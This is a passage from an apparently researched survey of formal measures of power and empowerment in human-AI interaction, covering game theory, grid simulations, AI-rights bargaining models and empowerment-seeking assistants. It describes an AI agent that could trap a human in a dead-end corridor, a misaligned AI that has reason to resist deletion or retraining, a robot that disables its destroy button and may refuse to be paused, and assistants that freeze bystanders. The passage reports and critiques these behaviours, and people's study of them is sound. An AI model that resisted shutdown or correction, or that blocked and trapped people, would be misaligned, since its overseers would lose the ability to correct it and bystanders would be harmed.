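Here σ is the full set of strategies, σ₋ᵢ is the strategies of every player except i, and f_i(t, a, σ₋ᵢ) is player i's average reward from action a when its goal is t. POWER is the reward from the best action for each goal, given the other players' actual strategies, averaged over the goals.

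### Opposite goals

In a constant-sum game, the players' rewards always add up to the same number, c. Stavrianos proves that the players' POWER then adds up to at least c, and to exactly c only at a Nash equilibrium.

The proof is short. Whatever a player's goal, its best action earns at least as much as the actions it really takes, because the largest of several numbers cannot be smaller than their average. Averaging over goals, each player's POWER is at least the reward that player actually expects. Adding up over the players gives

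Σ POWER(i, σ) ≥ Σ expected reward of i = c

The two sides are equal only in an equilibrium, where no player, with any goal it might have, could do better by switching to another action.

A player's POWER is its expected reward plus its regret, which is the extra reward it could get by switching to its best reply. In a constant-sum game, where the players' rewards always add up to c, total POWER therefore exceeds c by the sum of the players' regrets.

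Matching pennies is the simplest example. One player shows heads or tails while the other guesses. The guesser wins 1 if she is right, and otherwise the first player wins 1, so c = 1.

| How they play | Shower's POWER | Guesser's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose evenly | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| He shows heads 80% of the time, she guesses evenly | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| He shows heads 80% of the time, she always says heads | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

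If both players choose heads or tails with equal probability, the game is at equilibrium and neither can win more than half the time by changing strategy. If he instead shows heads 80 per cent of the time and she still guesses evenly, she wins only half the rounds, but her POWER is 0.8 because she could win 80 per cent by always saying heads. His POWER is still 0.5, because no strategy wins more than half the time against even guessing. Their total POWER is 0.3 higher than at equilibrium because she could win another 30 per cent of the rounds but doesn't.

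This explains why better play makes POWER scarcer. Her POWER of 0.8 comes from his bad habit. Once he evens out his choices, it falls to 0.5, while his stays the same because it depends only on what she does. Stavrianos gives the example of two beginners playing chess, where either could win easily by playing perfectly, so both have the power to win. Two experts make far fewer mistakes for each other to exploit.

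"Better" here has to mean harder to exploit. In the last row of the table, the guesser has noticed his habit and now wins 80 per cent of the rounds. But she has become completely predictable, so he could win every round by showing tails, and the total rises to 1.8. Stavrianos suggests that POWER becomes scarcer as agents get smarter and take the opportunities available to them. The theorem supports this for players who reach an equilibrium, but a player who learns to beat one particular opponent can raise the total before then.

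In the discussion under the post, the researcher Adam Shimi objected that the theorem neatly formalised something pretty obvious, that when not everyone can win a game, one player's better play leaves the others less room. Turner replied that he had expected the players' POWER to add up to the constant however they played, and that at first he didn't believe Stavrianos's theorem. Shimi then realised that he had been reading POWER as a measure of who will win, when it measures how well each player could do with the others held fixed, and he became a bit more enthusiastic.

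Shimi seems right that, at equilibrium, the result means little more than that the rewards add up to c. Less obviously, total POWER can exceed c, because it adds up abilities that the players cannot all use at once. Another reader disliked the implication that a group has more POWER the worse its members play, and proposed counting each player's share of the total instead. A reply in the thread objected that this would make the total constant by definition, when it can vary. Measuring control in an office by shares has the same defect, since the shares always add up to the same total.

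POWER also includes luck. Matching pennies works like the staircase light, with two people who want opposite things. If the guesser picks heads and tails equally often, the player who shows the coin wins half the time whatever he chooses, so he has 0 bits of control but a POWER of 0.5. If that player shows one side 80 per cent of the time, the guesser has 0.28 bits of control and a POWER of 0.8. Someone's POWER can therefore rise because her circumstances have improved, even if her choices matter no more than before.

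### Shared goals

At the other extreme, all players have identical rewards. Stavrianos suspects, but has not proved, that total POWER is then at its maximum, with every player at its best case. This cannot hold for every set of strategies. Suppose two colleagues each earn 2 if both follow plan X, 1 if both follow plan Y, and nothing if they choose differently. If both follow Y, neither gains by switching alone, so each has a POWER of 1, although the best case is 2. The agents in Capdepuy's collaborative world similarly settled on a poor equilibrium.

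A person and an AI system will rarely have identical or completely opposed goals. The constant-sum theorem applies only when the AI's gain is the person's loss in every outcome, which is a much stronger condition than having different goals.

### A human who never adapts

*Instrumental convergence* (Harris and Suo, 2022), the last in a series of posts, simulates agents between the extremes. One agent stands for a human and the other for a powerful AI system, and they move simultaneously around a grid of squares. A goal assigns a random reward between 0 and 1 to each arrangement of the two agents. The smallest grid, three squares by three, has 81 arrangements, because each agent can be on any of the nine squares and they can share one.

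The simulation assumes that the AI learns so much faster than the human that she seems to stand still. She first learns the best policy for each of her possible goals while the AI moves at random. Harris and Suo then freeze her policies and train the AI against them, one pair of goals at a time. Her POWER in arrangement s is

POWER_H(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[ V_H(s) − R_H(s) ]

V_H(s) is the total reward she collects from s onwards, with each step into the future counting γ times as much as the one before. R_H(s) is the reward for s itself, which she gets whatever she does next. The fraction in front converts the total into an average reward per step. The AI's POWER has the same form. The researchers then calculate the correlation between the two across all the arrangements.

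When the two agents had identical rewards, the correlation was necessarily 1, since they received the same rewards at the same moments. The human had the most POWER, 0.9206, when the AI was in the centre of the grid and she was in a corner. With the positions swapped she had 0.9139, so she gained slightly more from the AI's freedom of movement than from her own.

When the rewards were independent, the correlation between the human's POWER and the AI's fell to about −0.5. The human now had the most POWER when she was in the centre and the AI was in a corner, where it had the fewest options. The AI's POWER hardly depended on where she was, because it could exploit her fixed policy from almost anywhere. Harris and Suo call this instrumental misalignment by default, because arrangements that give one agent more POWER tend to give the other less even though their goals are unrelated. The POWER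 correlation rose with the reward correlation and reached zero when the reward correlation was about 0.2.

### Agents that block each other

In that small grid, the agents could pass through each other. The third post moved them to a 31-square maze, kept their goals independent, and compared free movement with a rule against sharing a square.

| Planning horizon | Correlation of POWER when they can share a square | When they cannot |
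|---|---|---|
| Short (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Long (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Physical obstruction reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents. When the agents are next to each other, each loses a move, so both have less POWER. In one such arrangement, the obstruction rule lowered the human's POWER from 0.680 to 0.640. Both agents do better by keeping their distance, and this shared interest offsets some of the conflict.

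For far-sighted agents, the same rule made things worse. The maze has a dead-end corridor, and the AI had its highest POWER when the human was inside and it was close enough to block the exit. The human had relatively little POWER in those positions. Harris and Suo saw signs of this option appear fairly abruptly as they raised γ above 0.9. An AI that plans far ahead benefits for as long as the human stays trapped. One that plans only a few moves ahead is physically able to trap her too but gains nothing from it, so tests on short-sighted systems could easily miss the possibility.

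### What the grids can show

Even when the goals in these experiments are independent, each agent's reward depends on where both agents stand, so whenever the AI moves, it changes what every square is worth to the human. If each agent cared only about its own square and could pass through the other, the human's POWER would depend only on her position and the AI's only on its own, and the correlation over the 81 arrangements would be exactly zero. The agents in the experiments are more like two people with unrelated tastes who share a thermostat. Whether unrelated goals lead to conflict depends on how much the parties' outcomes overlap, as it did for agents sharing a channel.

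A more serious limitation is that the human is frozen. She learned her policies when the AI moved at random, and she never adjusts to what it does now. POWER, as Turner and Stavrianos define it, would measure the best she could do against the trained AI. Her figure measures only the reward she gets, which in terms of the earlier sum leaves out her regret. When it drops, she may have lost options, or she may just be using old habits in a new situation. Harris agreed in the comments that the set-up is a useful model of the limit in which AI systems learn vastly faster than people, but a poor model of the transition. The set-up also rules out bargaining, because someone who cannot change her behaviour cannot make credible threats or promises.

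The threshold of 0.2 needs careful reading. To get a reward correlation of β, the researchers gave the agents identical goals with probability β and unrelated goals the rest of the time. Each arrangement's POWER is then a weighted average of the two extremes:

POWER at β = β × (POWER with identical goals) + (1 − β) × (POWER with unrelated goals)

The intermediate cases follow entirely from the two end points. A correlation of 0.2 describes an AI that has a one-in-five chance of sharing the human's goal completely. An AI that reliably agrees with her a little might need a higher or lower correlation, and Harris and Suo say that the shape of the curve depends strongly on how they mix the goals.

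Correlation is also a poor measure of goal agreement, as they point out, because it weighs all outcomes equally, while an AI that optimises gives priority to the outcomes it scores highest. Suppose a person scores 100 outcomes from 0 to 99, and an AI system gives them the same scores, except that it gives 100 to the outcome she scores 0. The correlation between their scores is 0.94, but if the AI gets its way, it brings about her worst outcome.

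The correlation of POWER has a different fault, which is that it measures which arrangements favour whom but not how much POWER either agent has overall. If the AI's arrival cut the human's POWER by 0.3 in every arrangement, the correlation would not change. A correlation of −0.5 is therefore evidence of a contest over positions, but it does not establish that control is zero-sum, and a positive correlation would not establish that the human had gained.

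Harris and Suo show that agents can end up competing without any hostility between them. They present their results as existence proofs drawn from a handful of examples, and it seems right to treat them that way.

### From useful to sought after

An AI system might benefit from POWER and still not pursue it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that even if power would raise the chance of achieving many goals, it does not follow that agents will pursue it, because the first claim is about goals and the second is about what agents do. Turner has a related worry about his own early work. He later put a warning at the top of his copy of Stavrianos's post that it is a misconception to treat a reward function as specifying an AI system's goal. Rewards shape a system during training, but the system may end up pursuing something else.

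*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) proves that no notion of power that could serve as a convergent goal ranks all the options an agent might face. In many situations, therefore, instrumental convergence cannot be used to predict what the agent will do. The paper argues that the predictions improve when agents have a chance at absolute or near-absolute power, which is also when humans have the most to lose.

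Yang and colleagues' simulations, described earlier, also suggest that a system's objective can matter more than its capability. The rate at which an assistant disempowered a bystander varied widely with the assistant's objective, even on identical grids, and did not rise steadily with its capability.

### Trade between parties who disagree

People cooperate every day with others whose goals they do not share. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), which tests whether self-interested language models can bargain, illustrates this with a simple example. Splitting a dollar is zero-sum, but someone who prefers apples and someone who prefers oranges can both gain by swapping fruit. Their interests still conflict over the exchange rate. A person who would happily give ten oranges for an apple may pretend to want it less in order to give only five.

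Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, base their case for peace on exchanges of this sort. They assume that companies will create capable AI systems with goals different from ours, and they ask how the law could respond. The law currently treats an AI system as property, so its owner may delete or retrain it at will. This gives a misaligned system a reason to resist, and the prospect of resistance gives humans a reason to attack first. In their model, an "attack" is anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals, including shutting an AI system down.

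| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans leave AI alone** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. Both therefore attack, and each gets a payoff of 1,000. If neither had attacked, each would have gotten 3,000.

Giving AI systems a right not to be deleted may not be enough. Such a right transfers value from humans to the AI, so it works only if the total is large enough to satisfy both. Humans need a payoff above 3,000 to prefer exploiting an AI system to leaving it alone, and the AI needs more than 1,000 to prefer obedience to revolt. A transfer of 1,500 satisfies both if a one-sided attack yields 5,000, but no transfer can if it yields 3,999. The AI also has little reason to believe a promise that humans would profit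 from breaking.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts can enforce small deals, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine. Without enforcement, each party fears that the other will take the goods and give nothing in return, so they don't trade and each gets a payoff of 1. With enforcement, each gets 3 per deal, and they can trade again the next day. After 1,667 deals each has 5,001, more than a successful attack would have brought.

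According to the paper, discounting the future would, in general, only mean that more deals are needed. This is true only for very patient parties. If each deal counts for 0.1 per cent less than the one before, an endless series of them is worth 3/0.001 = 3,000, and attacking remains the better choice. The argument needs a discount below 0.06 per cent per deal. The paper acknowledges that the series must also have no known end, because near a fixed end the remaining deals would be worth less than an attack.

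Even with enough deals ahead, peace is only one of two equilibria. If one side expects an attack, it does better to attack as well (1,000 against 0). Game theorists call this a stag hunt. If V is the value of lasting trade to each side, cooperation is the better choice as long as the chance that the other side attacks is below

(V − 5,000)/(V − 4,000)

At V = 10,000 that is 83 per cent, so even a suspicious party should cooperate. At V = 6,000 it is 50 per cent, and at V = 5,001, where trade is worth barely more than conquest, it is 0.1 per cent. Salib and Goldstein want to grant the rights early, while AI systems are still weak, partly so that the humans' intention to cooperate is clear before anyone has to guess at it.

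Studies of humans offer some support for the argument that trade promotes peace. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This is decent evidence that trade reduces hostility between groups of roughly similar abilities, but weaker evidence that it would do so when one side may soon surpass the other at everything.

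### Better off and less in control

The payoffs in these tables measure how well each side does by its own standards, not who decides what. When humans trade computing time for a vaccine, people live longer and can do more, so their control may well increase too. But the AI system gains computing power to use as it likes, including to improve its position in the next negotiation. Both sides can gain from every deal while the ability to win a conflict gradually shifts from one side to the other.

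Salib and Goldstein accept that rights could make a manageable opponent unbeatable, because an AI system could use its property to buy weapons or political influence, or to make itself more capable. They suggest making the rights conditional on duties, such as a ban on AI systems improving themselves without human oversight. They also argue that peace depends on whether winning is worth more than continued trade, not on who would win. A very capable AI might still prefer to trade because its time is valuable and humans can take over its lesser tasks. Humans would then rely on the AI's continued interest in their work to keep the peace.

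Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models the bargain and compares the peaceful agreement with life before AI, whereas Salib and Goldstein compare peace with war. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if talks broke down (its disagreement point). For humans, this can be worse than what they had before AI, since an AI system that outbids them for land and energy can hurt them without a war.

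In the model, humans receive a share x of all resources and get a payoff of 1 − e^(−sx), where s is how productive those resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans have everything and s is 1, so their payoff is 0.63. If AI raises s to 5, they get the same payoff with only a fifth of the resources, while something else controls the other four fifths. Mohseni uses this to find the point at which humans break even, but it also illustrates how a deal that looks fair can maintain human welfare while greatly reducing human control.

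Humans may not get even that fifth. An AI with no concern for them will concede at most what it gains from their cooperation. Let θ be the AI's independence, the fraction of its output that it could produce without humans. If the AI would lose nothing in a conflict, it will concede at most a share of 1 − θ, so with s = 5 no deal can keep humans at their old level once θ reaches 0.8. An AI with strong bargaining power can push them below that level at a lower θ. Suppose humans would lose half of what they had before if talks broke down, and the AI needs to give them only 5 per cent of resources to keep them working. As the AI's bargaining power grows, their payoff falls towards 0.32, half the original level, though they would still rather accept than refuse.

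Humans have a second source of leverage if they can make conflict damaging to the AI, and Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency. Mohseni agrees that this can work, but only while the damage remains large relative to what the AI can produce. All three agree that an AI with no use for humans and nothing to fear from them would have no reason to bargain, but they differ on how soon that might happen. Salib and Goldstein expect comparative advantage to keep human work valuable long after AI systems are better at every task. Mohseni answers that what humans add has to be worth more than the share of resources they need. This point seems stronger, and Salib and Goldstein themselves allow that if energy is what limits the AI, keeping humans alive could take more energy than their work is worth.

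Once the leverage is gone, goal agreement has to do all the work. Mohseni represents it by α, the weight that the AI gives to the human payoff as against its own output, from 0 to 1. For a fully independent AI that produces κ per unit of resources, the weight needed to keep humans at their old level is at least

α = κx_h / (κx_h + 0.63)

where x_h is the share they need. With x_h at one fifth, α has to be at least 0.24 when κ is 1, 0.76 when κ is 10 and 0.97 when κ is 100. The figures depend on the units in which one measures the two payoffs, but for any fixed units the requirement approaches 1 as κ grows, because each unit of resources left to humans costs the AI more and more of what it wants. The grid experiments might have suggested that a modest amount of agreement is enough, but here no fixed amount is.

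The steep rise depends on the assumption that the AI's appetite for resources outgrows the human ability to use them. If AI makes human resources more productive at the same rate as its own, κx_h stays constant and so does this minimum. An AI whose goals are easy to satisfy could also leave humans plenty while giving up little. But Mohseni finds that some alignment is still necessary if people value being able to correct the AI as well as what they consume, because they are then better off than before only if the AI cares enough about them to accept correction.

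## Assistants built to increase human control

A designer could make human control an AI system's objective. The system would use its capability to widen the range of outcomes a person can bring about, and it could do this without information about what she wants. In Shah and colleagues' simulation, the pendulum that helped another upright had an objective of this kind.

### Help without knowing the goal

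Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, turned this idea into a training method and tested it with people. They illustrate it with a robot that operates four doors. A person wants to go through door C, but the robot wrongly infers that she wants B and opens only B. A robot that tries to increase her empowerment opens both B and C. It leaves A shut because she can't fit through it, and leaves D shut because it leads to the same place as C.

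The robot learns by trial and error from the reward

R = R_original + c × E_human

where R_original covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, E_human is the person's empowerment, and c is the weight on it.

In a simulated test, heavy blocks hemmed a person in, and only the robot could move them. Du and colleagues compared their empowering robot with one that guessed the person's goal from her movements. When she started in the middle of the grid, the guessing robot always got her to her goal if it had two candidate goals and one of them was right. She got there 55 per cent of the time if neither was right, and 50 per cent if the robot treated every square as a candidate. In the failures, the robot put a block on her actual goal. She then waited beside it, which gave the robot no further evidence, so the two were stuck. She always reached her goal with the empowering robot,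 but took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 with the guessing robot at its best.

Twenty people then played a video game where they had to land a spacecraft between two flags. An AI copilot could change their commands but couldn't see the flags. Computing empowerment was too slow for live play, so the researchers simulated ten random continuations from each state and rewarded the copilot for the spread in where the lander ended up. Players landed successfully 33 per cent of the time with this copilot and 17 per cent with one trained without that reward. The rewarded copilot steadied the lander but somewhat limited players' use of the side thrusters, so they had less control over the engines but more control over where they landed.

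When the weight c was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. Hovering scores well on the objective because the lander can still go almost anywhere, but the player wanted to land. A system that optimizes only for open options has an incentive to stop people from choosing, because every choice closes off others. The spread of end points is also a poor measure of empowerment if some states are noisier than others, because noise scatters the lander whatever the player does.

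### Where a coding assistant should stop

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the same objective to language models that complete a programmer's code. These assistants often start well, then guess wrong about a decision the programmer had to make, and she has to fix the code that depends on that guess. Ellis and colleagues wanted the assistant to write the predictable code and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make.

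The researchers reason that a programmer exercises little control when she types something anyone could have predicted. The information her next piece of text gives about the future program can't exceed the uncertainty about that text, which a language model can estimate. The researchers cut a finished program at a random point and had a model calculate how likely the actual continuation was. They trained the assistant on the longest stretch whose overall probability stayed above 2^(−η), where η is a threshold they chose.

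Suppose each token (a word or part of one) has a probability of 0.9. With η = 0.32, the setting in the main simulations, the cut-off is 0.80, so the stretch ends after two tokens (0.9² = 0.81, but 0.9³ = 0.73). With η = 4, the setting in the user study, the cut-off is 0.0625, so the stretch ends after 26 tokens. A single token with a probability of 0.05 ends the stretch under either setting.

Uncertainty is only an upper limit on empowerment, so the rule can stop in the wrong places. For example, a variable's name may be hard to predict but make no difference to what the program does.

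The method needs no human feedback. The training programs were the language model Gemma's attempts at 4,138 competition problems. In simulations where Gemma also played the programmer, a small assistant trained this way led to correct programs more than twice as often as the strongest alternative. Using Gemma for both roles probably inflated this result, but the method also did better than the alternatives when a different model played the programmer.

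In the user study, 18 people spent 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order and without knowing which was which. The comparison assistant was the same model without the training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| | Trained to empower | Limited to 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
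| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

Seventy-eight per cent of participants said they would rather use the empowering assistant (p = 0.015). Sixty-one per cent found its suggestions more relevant, but that result could easily be chance in a group this size. Judging from the figures, each person accepted roughly 17 suggestions from the empowering assistant and 21 from the other, so most people preferred the assistant that contributed less often.

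That fits the idea that programmers like to make their own decisions, but they may just have liked fewer and shorter interruptions. Users' preferences are also weak evidence of how much control they have. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large-scale study of how people use AI assistants, warns that systems optimised for short-term user satisfaction may develop behaviour that undermines users' long-term empowerment.

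### Counting the goals a person can attain

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) designed an objective for AI systems that deal with many people over a long time. They fault empowerment for leaving out goals and for assuming that people make perfect use of their actions.

In their measure, a goal is any condition of the world that a person might want. For each goal g, the AI system estimates V(g), the chance that she would attain it if she had it, given how she and everyone else can be expected to behave. Her power in bits is

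W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all her possible goals. Heitzig and Potham set ζ to 2, which makes unreliable options count for less. Someone who can attain any one of four goals for certain has log₂ 4 = 2 bits, the same as her empowerment. If she can pick only a pair of outcomes and a machine picks at random within it, she attains each goal half the time. Her power is then log₂ (4 × ¼) = 0 bits, although her empowerment is 1 bit. If all four outcomes come up at random whatever she does, her power is −2 bits.

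The estimate of V(g) depends on a model of human behaviour. In this model, people sometimes act from habit, which includes following social norms. Otherwise they tend to choose the actions that best serve their goals, but they make mistakes. As a result, the measure reflects the harm done by a rewired interface like the one Ruiz-Serra and colleagues imagined, whereas empowerment does not.

The AI system combines people's power by adding up −2^(−ξW) over everyone, where W is a person's power in bits and ξ = 1. A person with no bits contributes −1, a person with 1 bit contributes −½, and a person with unlimited power contributes 0. Taking away someone's last yes-or-no choice therefore lowers the total by ½, which is more than the total could ever rise from giving more power to one other person who already has 1 bit.

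This protects her against one beneficiary but not against several, which follows from a result in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026). That paper derives a revised version of the objective from axioms. If her loss raised two other people from 1 bit to 3, they would gain a total of ¾, and the system would accept the trade. To protect her last choice against gains to a million people, ξ would have to be about 20.

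The system also counts future power, giving later power slightly less weight and preferring a steady level to a fluctuating one. It is more likely to choose actions with higher totals, but does not always choose the highest, partly in case the measure has missed something important about power.

In a small world where no state can recur, a computer can calculate all this exactly by working backwards from the final states. For larger worlds, Heitzig and Potham propose learning in two phases. The system first learns how people would act for each goal they might have. It then keeps that model fixed while it learns its own behaviour and people's resulting power together. They tested this on a small grid where a locked door stood between a simulated human and her goal. The robot didn't know the goal and got no reward when she reached it. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked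 the door and moved out of her way.

### What such a system would do

Most of the behaviour that Heitzig and Potham describe comes from worked examples. One example concerns how many options to offer a person. If β measures how reliably she picks the option she wants, the best number is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), which is about six when β = 2 and ζ = 2.

| Options offered | Chance she picks the one she wants | Power (W) | Empowerment |
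|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits | 1 bit |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits | 2.58 bits |
| 16 | 33% | 0.80 bits | 4 bits |
| 100 | 7% | −1.05 bits | 6.64 bits |

A system that maximised her empowerment would keep adding options long after she had lost track of them.

Another example shows why the system would commit itself in advance. Suppose a robot can do one of two tasks. If it just does the first, the person has 0 bits. If it labels two buttons and commits itself to obeying them, a competent user has 1 bit. If it decides privately what each button will do, she has to press at random, so she gets the task she wants half the time and has −1 bit, which is worse than having no buttons. Heitzig and Potham encourage such commitments in their 2025 model by assuming that people expect the worst action the robot has not ruled out. They say they chose this assumption for the incentive it creates,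 not for its realism.

The robot would also check instructions before acting on them. If a person gives the wrong command one time in ten and each step of delay costs 1 per cent, her discounted chance of getting what she wants is 0.891 when the robot obeys at once, 0.964 when it asks for confirmation once, and 0.958 when it asks twice. (The 2025 paper recommended asking twice, because its formula left out the delay in the final, successful round.)

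The off-switch example is less reassuring. The robot can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. Each enabled button gives the person another choice, but pressing it deprives her of the robot's help, permanently if she destroys the robot. For most settings, the robot enables the pause button and disables the destroy button. In one calculation, where the person has 100 bits with the robot's help and 90 without it, the robot leaves the pause button enabled only if it expects her to press it less than about one time in eleven.

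A robot may therefore refuse to be paused if it judges, using its own model of the world, that it is very useful. People most need a pause button when that model is wrong, but the robot's calculation can't account for this because the model always treats the robot's help as real. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system assume a small chance that it will break down or start working against people, which should discourage it from making people dependent on it. They present this as an optional refinement, but it seems to me closer to a necessity.

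The objective also does not limit the AI system's own control. A robot that does research and shares its findings may understand some findings that no human can, and so gain more control than the people it works for. It might also leave people with false beliefs about one another if the truth would lead them to a worse outcome. Heitzig and Potham leave open whether these effects are undesirable, since the effects occur only when they increase human power as the objective measures it. They call for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach, and for tests with real people, which they consider crucial.

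### When someone else is in the room

Du and colleagues and Ellis and colleagues built assistants for one person at a time. Yang and colleagues include a bystander in their grids and prove a theorem about when an assistant reduces the bystander's control. It concerns trade-off actions, which raise the user's empowerment over time and lower the bystander's, compared with an assistant that acts at random. Suppose the trained assistant takes the equivalent of ten more such actions than the random one, and each lowers the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.1 bits. The bystander loses at least 1 bit, and so ends up with less control unless the assistant's other actions give back at least that much. The theorem mostly adds up losses, but it helps identify their cause. A narrow corridor makes it possible to block someone, and the loss depends on how often the assistant does so.

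The experiments compared an assistant whose objective was to increase the user's empowerment with one that inferred the user's goal and helped with it. Both were tested on the same layouts, 100 for each level of capability. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost control.

| What the assistant could do | Increase the user's empowerment | Infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
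| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the objectives could be chance in the top two rows but is far too large for that in the bottom two, so the choice of objective mattered most when the assistant could do the most. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because her movements interfered with the user's goal. The empowering assistant calculated the user's options as if the bystander moved at random, so it had already accounted for her movements and had less reason to stop them. The empowering assistant also did less harm when it could move any box, perhaps because it had more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way.

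The assistants caused these losses in several ways. One that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal. Another built a bottleneck out of boxes and stood in it. A third left the bystander shut in the corner where she had started, because the user never needed to go there. This last case counts as a loss only because a random assistant would sometimes have let her out by accident. She was no worse off than she would have been with an assistant that did nothing.

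The percentages therefore don't indicate how often real assistants harm bystanders. They depend on the reference assistant, and they come from five-by-five grids where the user started boxed in so that she needed help.

The obvious remedy is to include the bystander in the assistant's objective. In 106 layouts where the user's own assistant had reduced the bystander's empowerment, Yang and colleagues tried an assistant that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52 per cent of the layouts and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user reached her goals less often.

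An assistant that maximizes a plain sum can still reduce one person's control to increase another's. If the user went from 3 bits to 5 while the bystander went from 1 to 0, the sum would rise from 4 to 5. Under Heitzig and Potham's rule, with ξ = 1, the score would fall from −0.63 to −1.03, so the assistant would leave the bystander her choice. But to apply either rule, the assistant needs information about who is affected and what each of them can do, and Yang and colleagues doubt that this is realistic with many bystanders.

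## Tools, machine autonomy and the range of human options

A lift widens what its passengers can do without having any model of their empowerment. Most machines that give people control are like this. They do one job, and a person decides when and for what purpose. As the job grows from moving a cabin to writing a program, the machine makes more of the decisions involved, and engineers have long disagreed about whether those decisions reduce the human's control.

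### One scale or two

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people could operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms remotely, and introduced a widely cited list of ten levels of automation. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it offers a complete set of options, and at level 3 it narrows them to a few. At level 5 it carries out its own suggestion if the human approves, and at level 7 it acts first and informs the human afterwards. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human.

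For a single decision, the list is right that more control for one party means less for the other. Suppose an underwater arm can make 8 different movements. If the computer offers the operator all 8, she controls 3 bits of the decision. If it narrows them to 2, she controls 1 bit and the computer controls the other 2 bits. If it acts first and informs her later, she controls none.

A single scale also suits people who assess risk, because they want to know how much a system can do before a person checks it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ranks AI agents, which are systems that use tools to take actions, by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An observer can only read the agent's logs and press an emergency off switch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these five levels and requires stricter controls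 at higher levels.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman thinks this way of ranking machines has misled designers. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he puts automation and human control on separate axes and argues that good designs can be high on both. In The Next Web's *Why we need human-centered AI*, he calls the single scale a "misguided idea that it is a zero-sum game". One of his examples is the phone camera, which sets the aperture and focus and compensates for shaking hands, while the user previews the picture and can touch the spot that should be sharp.

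The best objection to the single scale is that it counts decisions regardless of whether anyone wanted to make them. A thermostat might offer 16 temperatures and switch the boiler on or off 40 times a day. The machine then makes 40 decisions and the resident makes 1, but her setting and the weather together determine all 40, so the machine adds no choice of its own. The thermostat gives her 4 bits of control over the temperature, which she could otherwise have only by switching the boiler by hand all day.

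Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens took an intermediate position in 2000, proposing to rate a machine separately on gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Their scheme would rate the thermostat high on acting and low on deciding. Shneiderman objects that the scheme still implies full automation is the goal.

His own picture has a different weakness. Nobody has said how to measure control, its vertical axis, and he lists objective measures as work still to do. Without them, where a design belongs is a matter of opinion. For example, he cites spell-checking as a feature that preserves user control, but *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of the field, puts a word processor with a spell-checker in the corner where control and automation are both low.

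Shneiderman describes two versions of a morphine pump. In the simple one, the patient squeezes a trigger for each dose, and a lock prevents another for six to ten minutes. With a ten-minute lock she can take zero to six doses an hour, which gives her up to 2.8 bits of control, whereas a fixed drip gives her none. In the version Shneiderman prefers, she still squeezes the trigger, but sensors and machine learning choose the dose. She may well be safer and in less pain. But a person and a machine can both have a lot to decide only if they decide different things, and here the machine decides part of what the patient's squeezing used to decide. Shneiderman still rates human control as high in both versions.

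Some tasks leave no time for a person to decide. Shneiderman accepts this for airbags, pacemakers and anti-lock brakes. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) adds trading algorithms, which can destabilise a market before their supervisors react. Those supervisors formally have full authority, but they can't use it in time.

### When a tool amplifies a person's control

A machine widens a person's options when it gives her choices she lacked without taking away those she had. The machine amplifies her control if the outcome depends on her choice, she can stop or undo what it does, and the machine does something she couldn't do or had no time for.

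In a lift, the outcome follows the passenger's choice. In a building with 20 floors, the buttons give her 4.3 bits of control over where she gets out. Software decides which cabin comes and where the empty ones wait, but this doesn't change the floor she reaches. If the software also chose the floor, the lift could be just as fast, but she would have no control over where she got out.

Someone can stop a dishwasher halfway through to add a plate. The designers of the Boeing 737 MAX believed that one of its automatic flight-control systems could not fail, so they left it out of the manual and didn't train pilots to override it. This left pilots without control, because they couldn't use an override they didn't know about. When a machine acts too fast to stop, people may be able to undo its effects instead. Shneiderman notes that after a market crash caused by high-speed trading, market managers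 with good logs can often repair the damage.

The dishwasher meets the last condition less well. It washes plates that people could wash by hand, so it saves its owner time but makes no new outcomes possible. If a restaurant buys one and cuts the kitchen hand's hours, the gain goes to the restaurant. By contrast, a phone camera that compensates for a shaking hand in poor light lets its owner take photographs they could not otherwise have taken.

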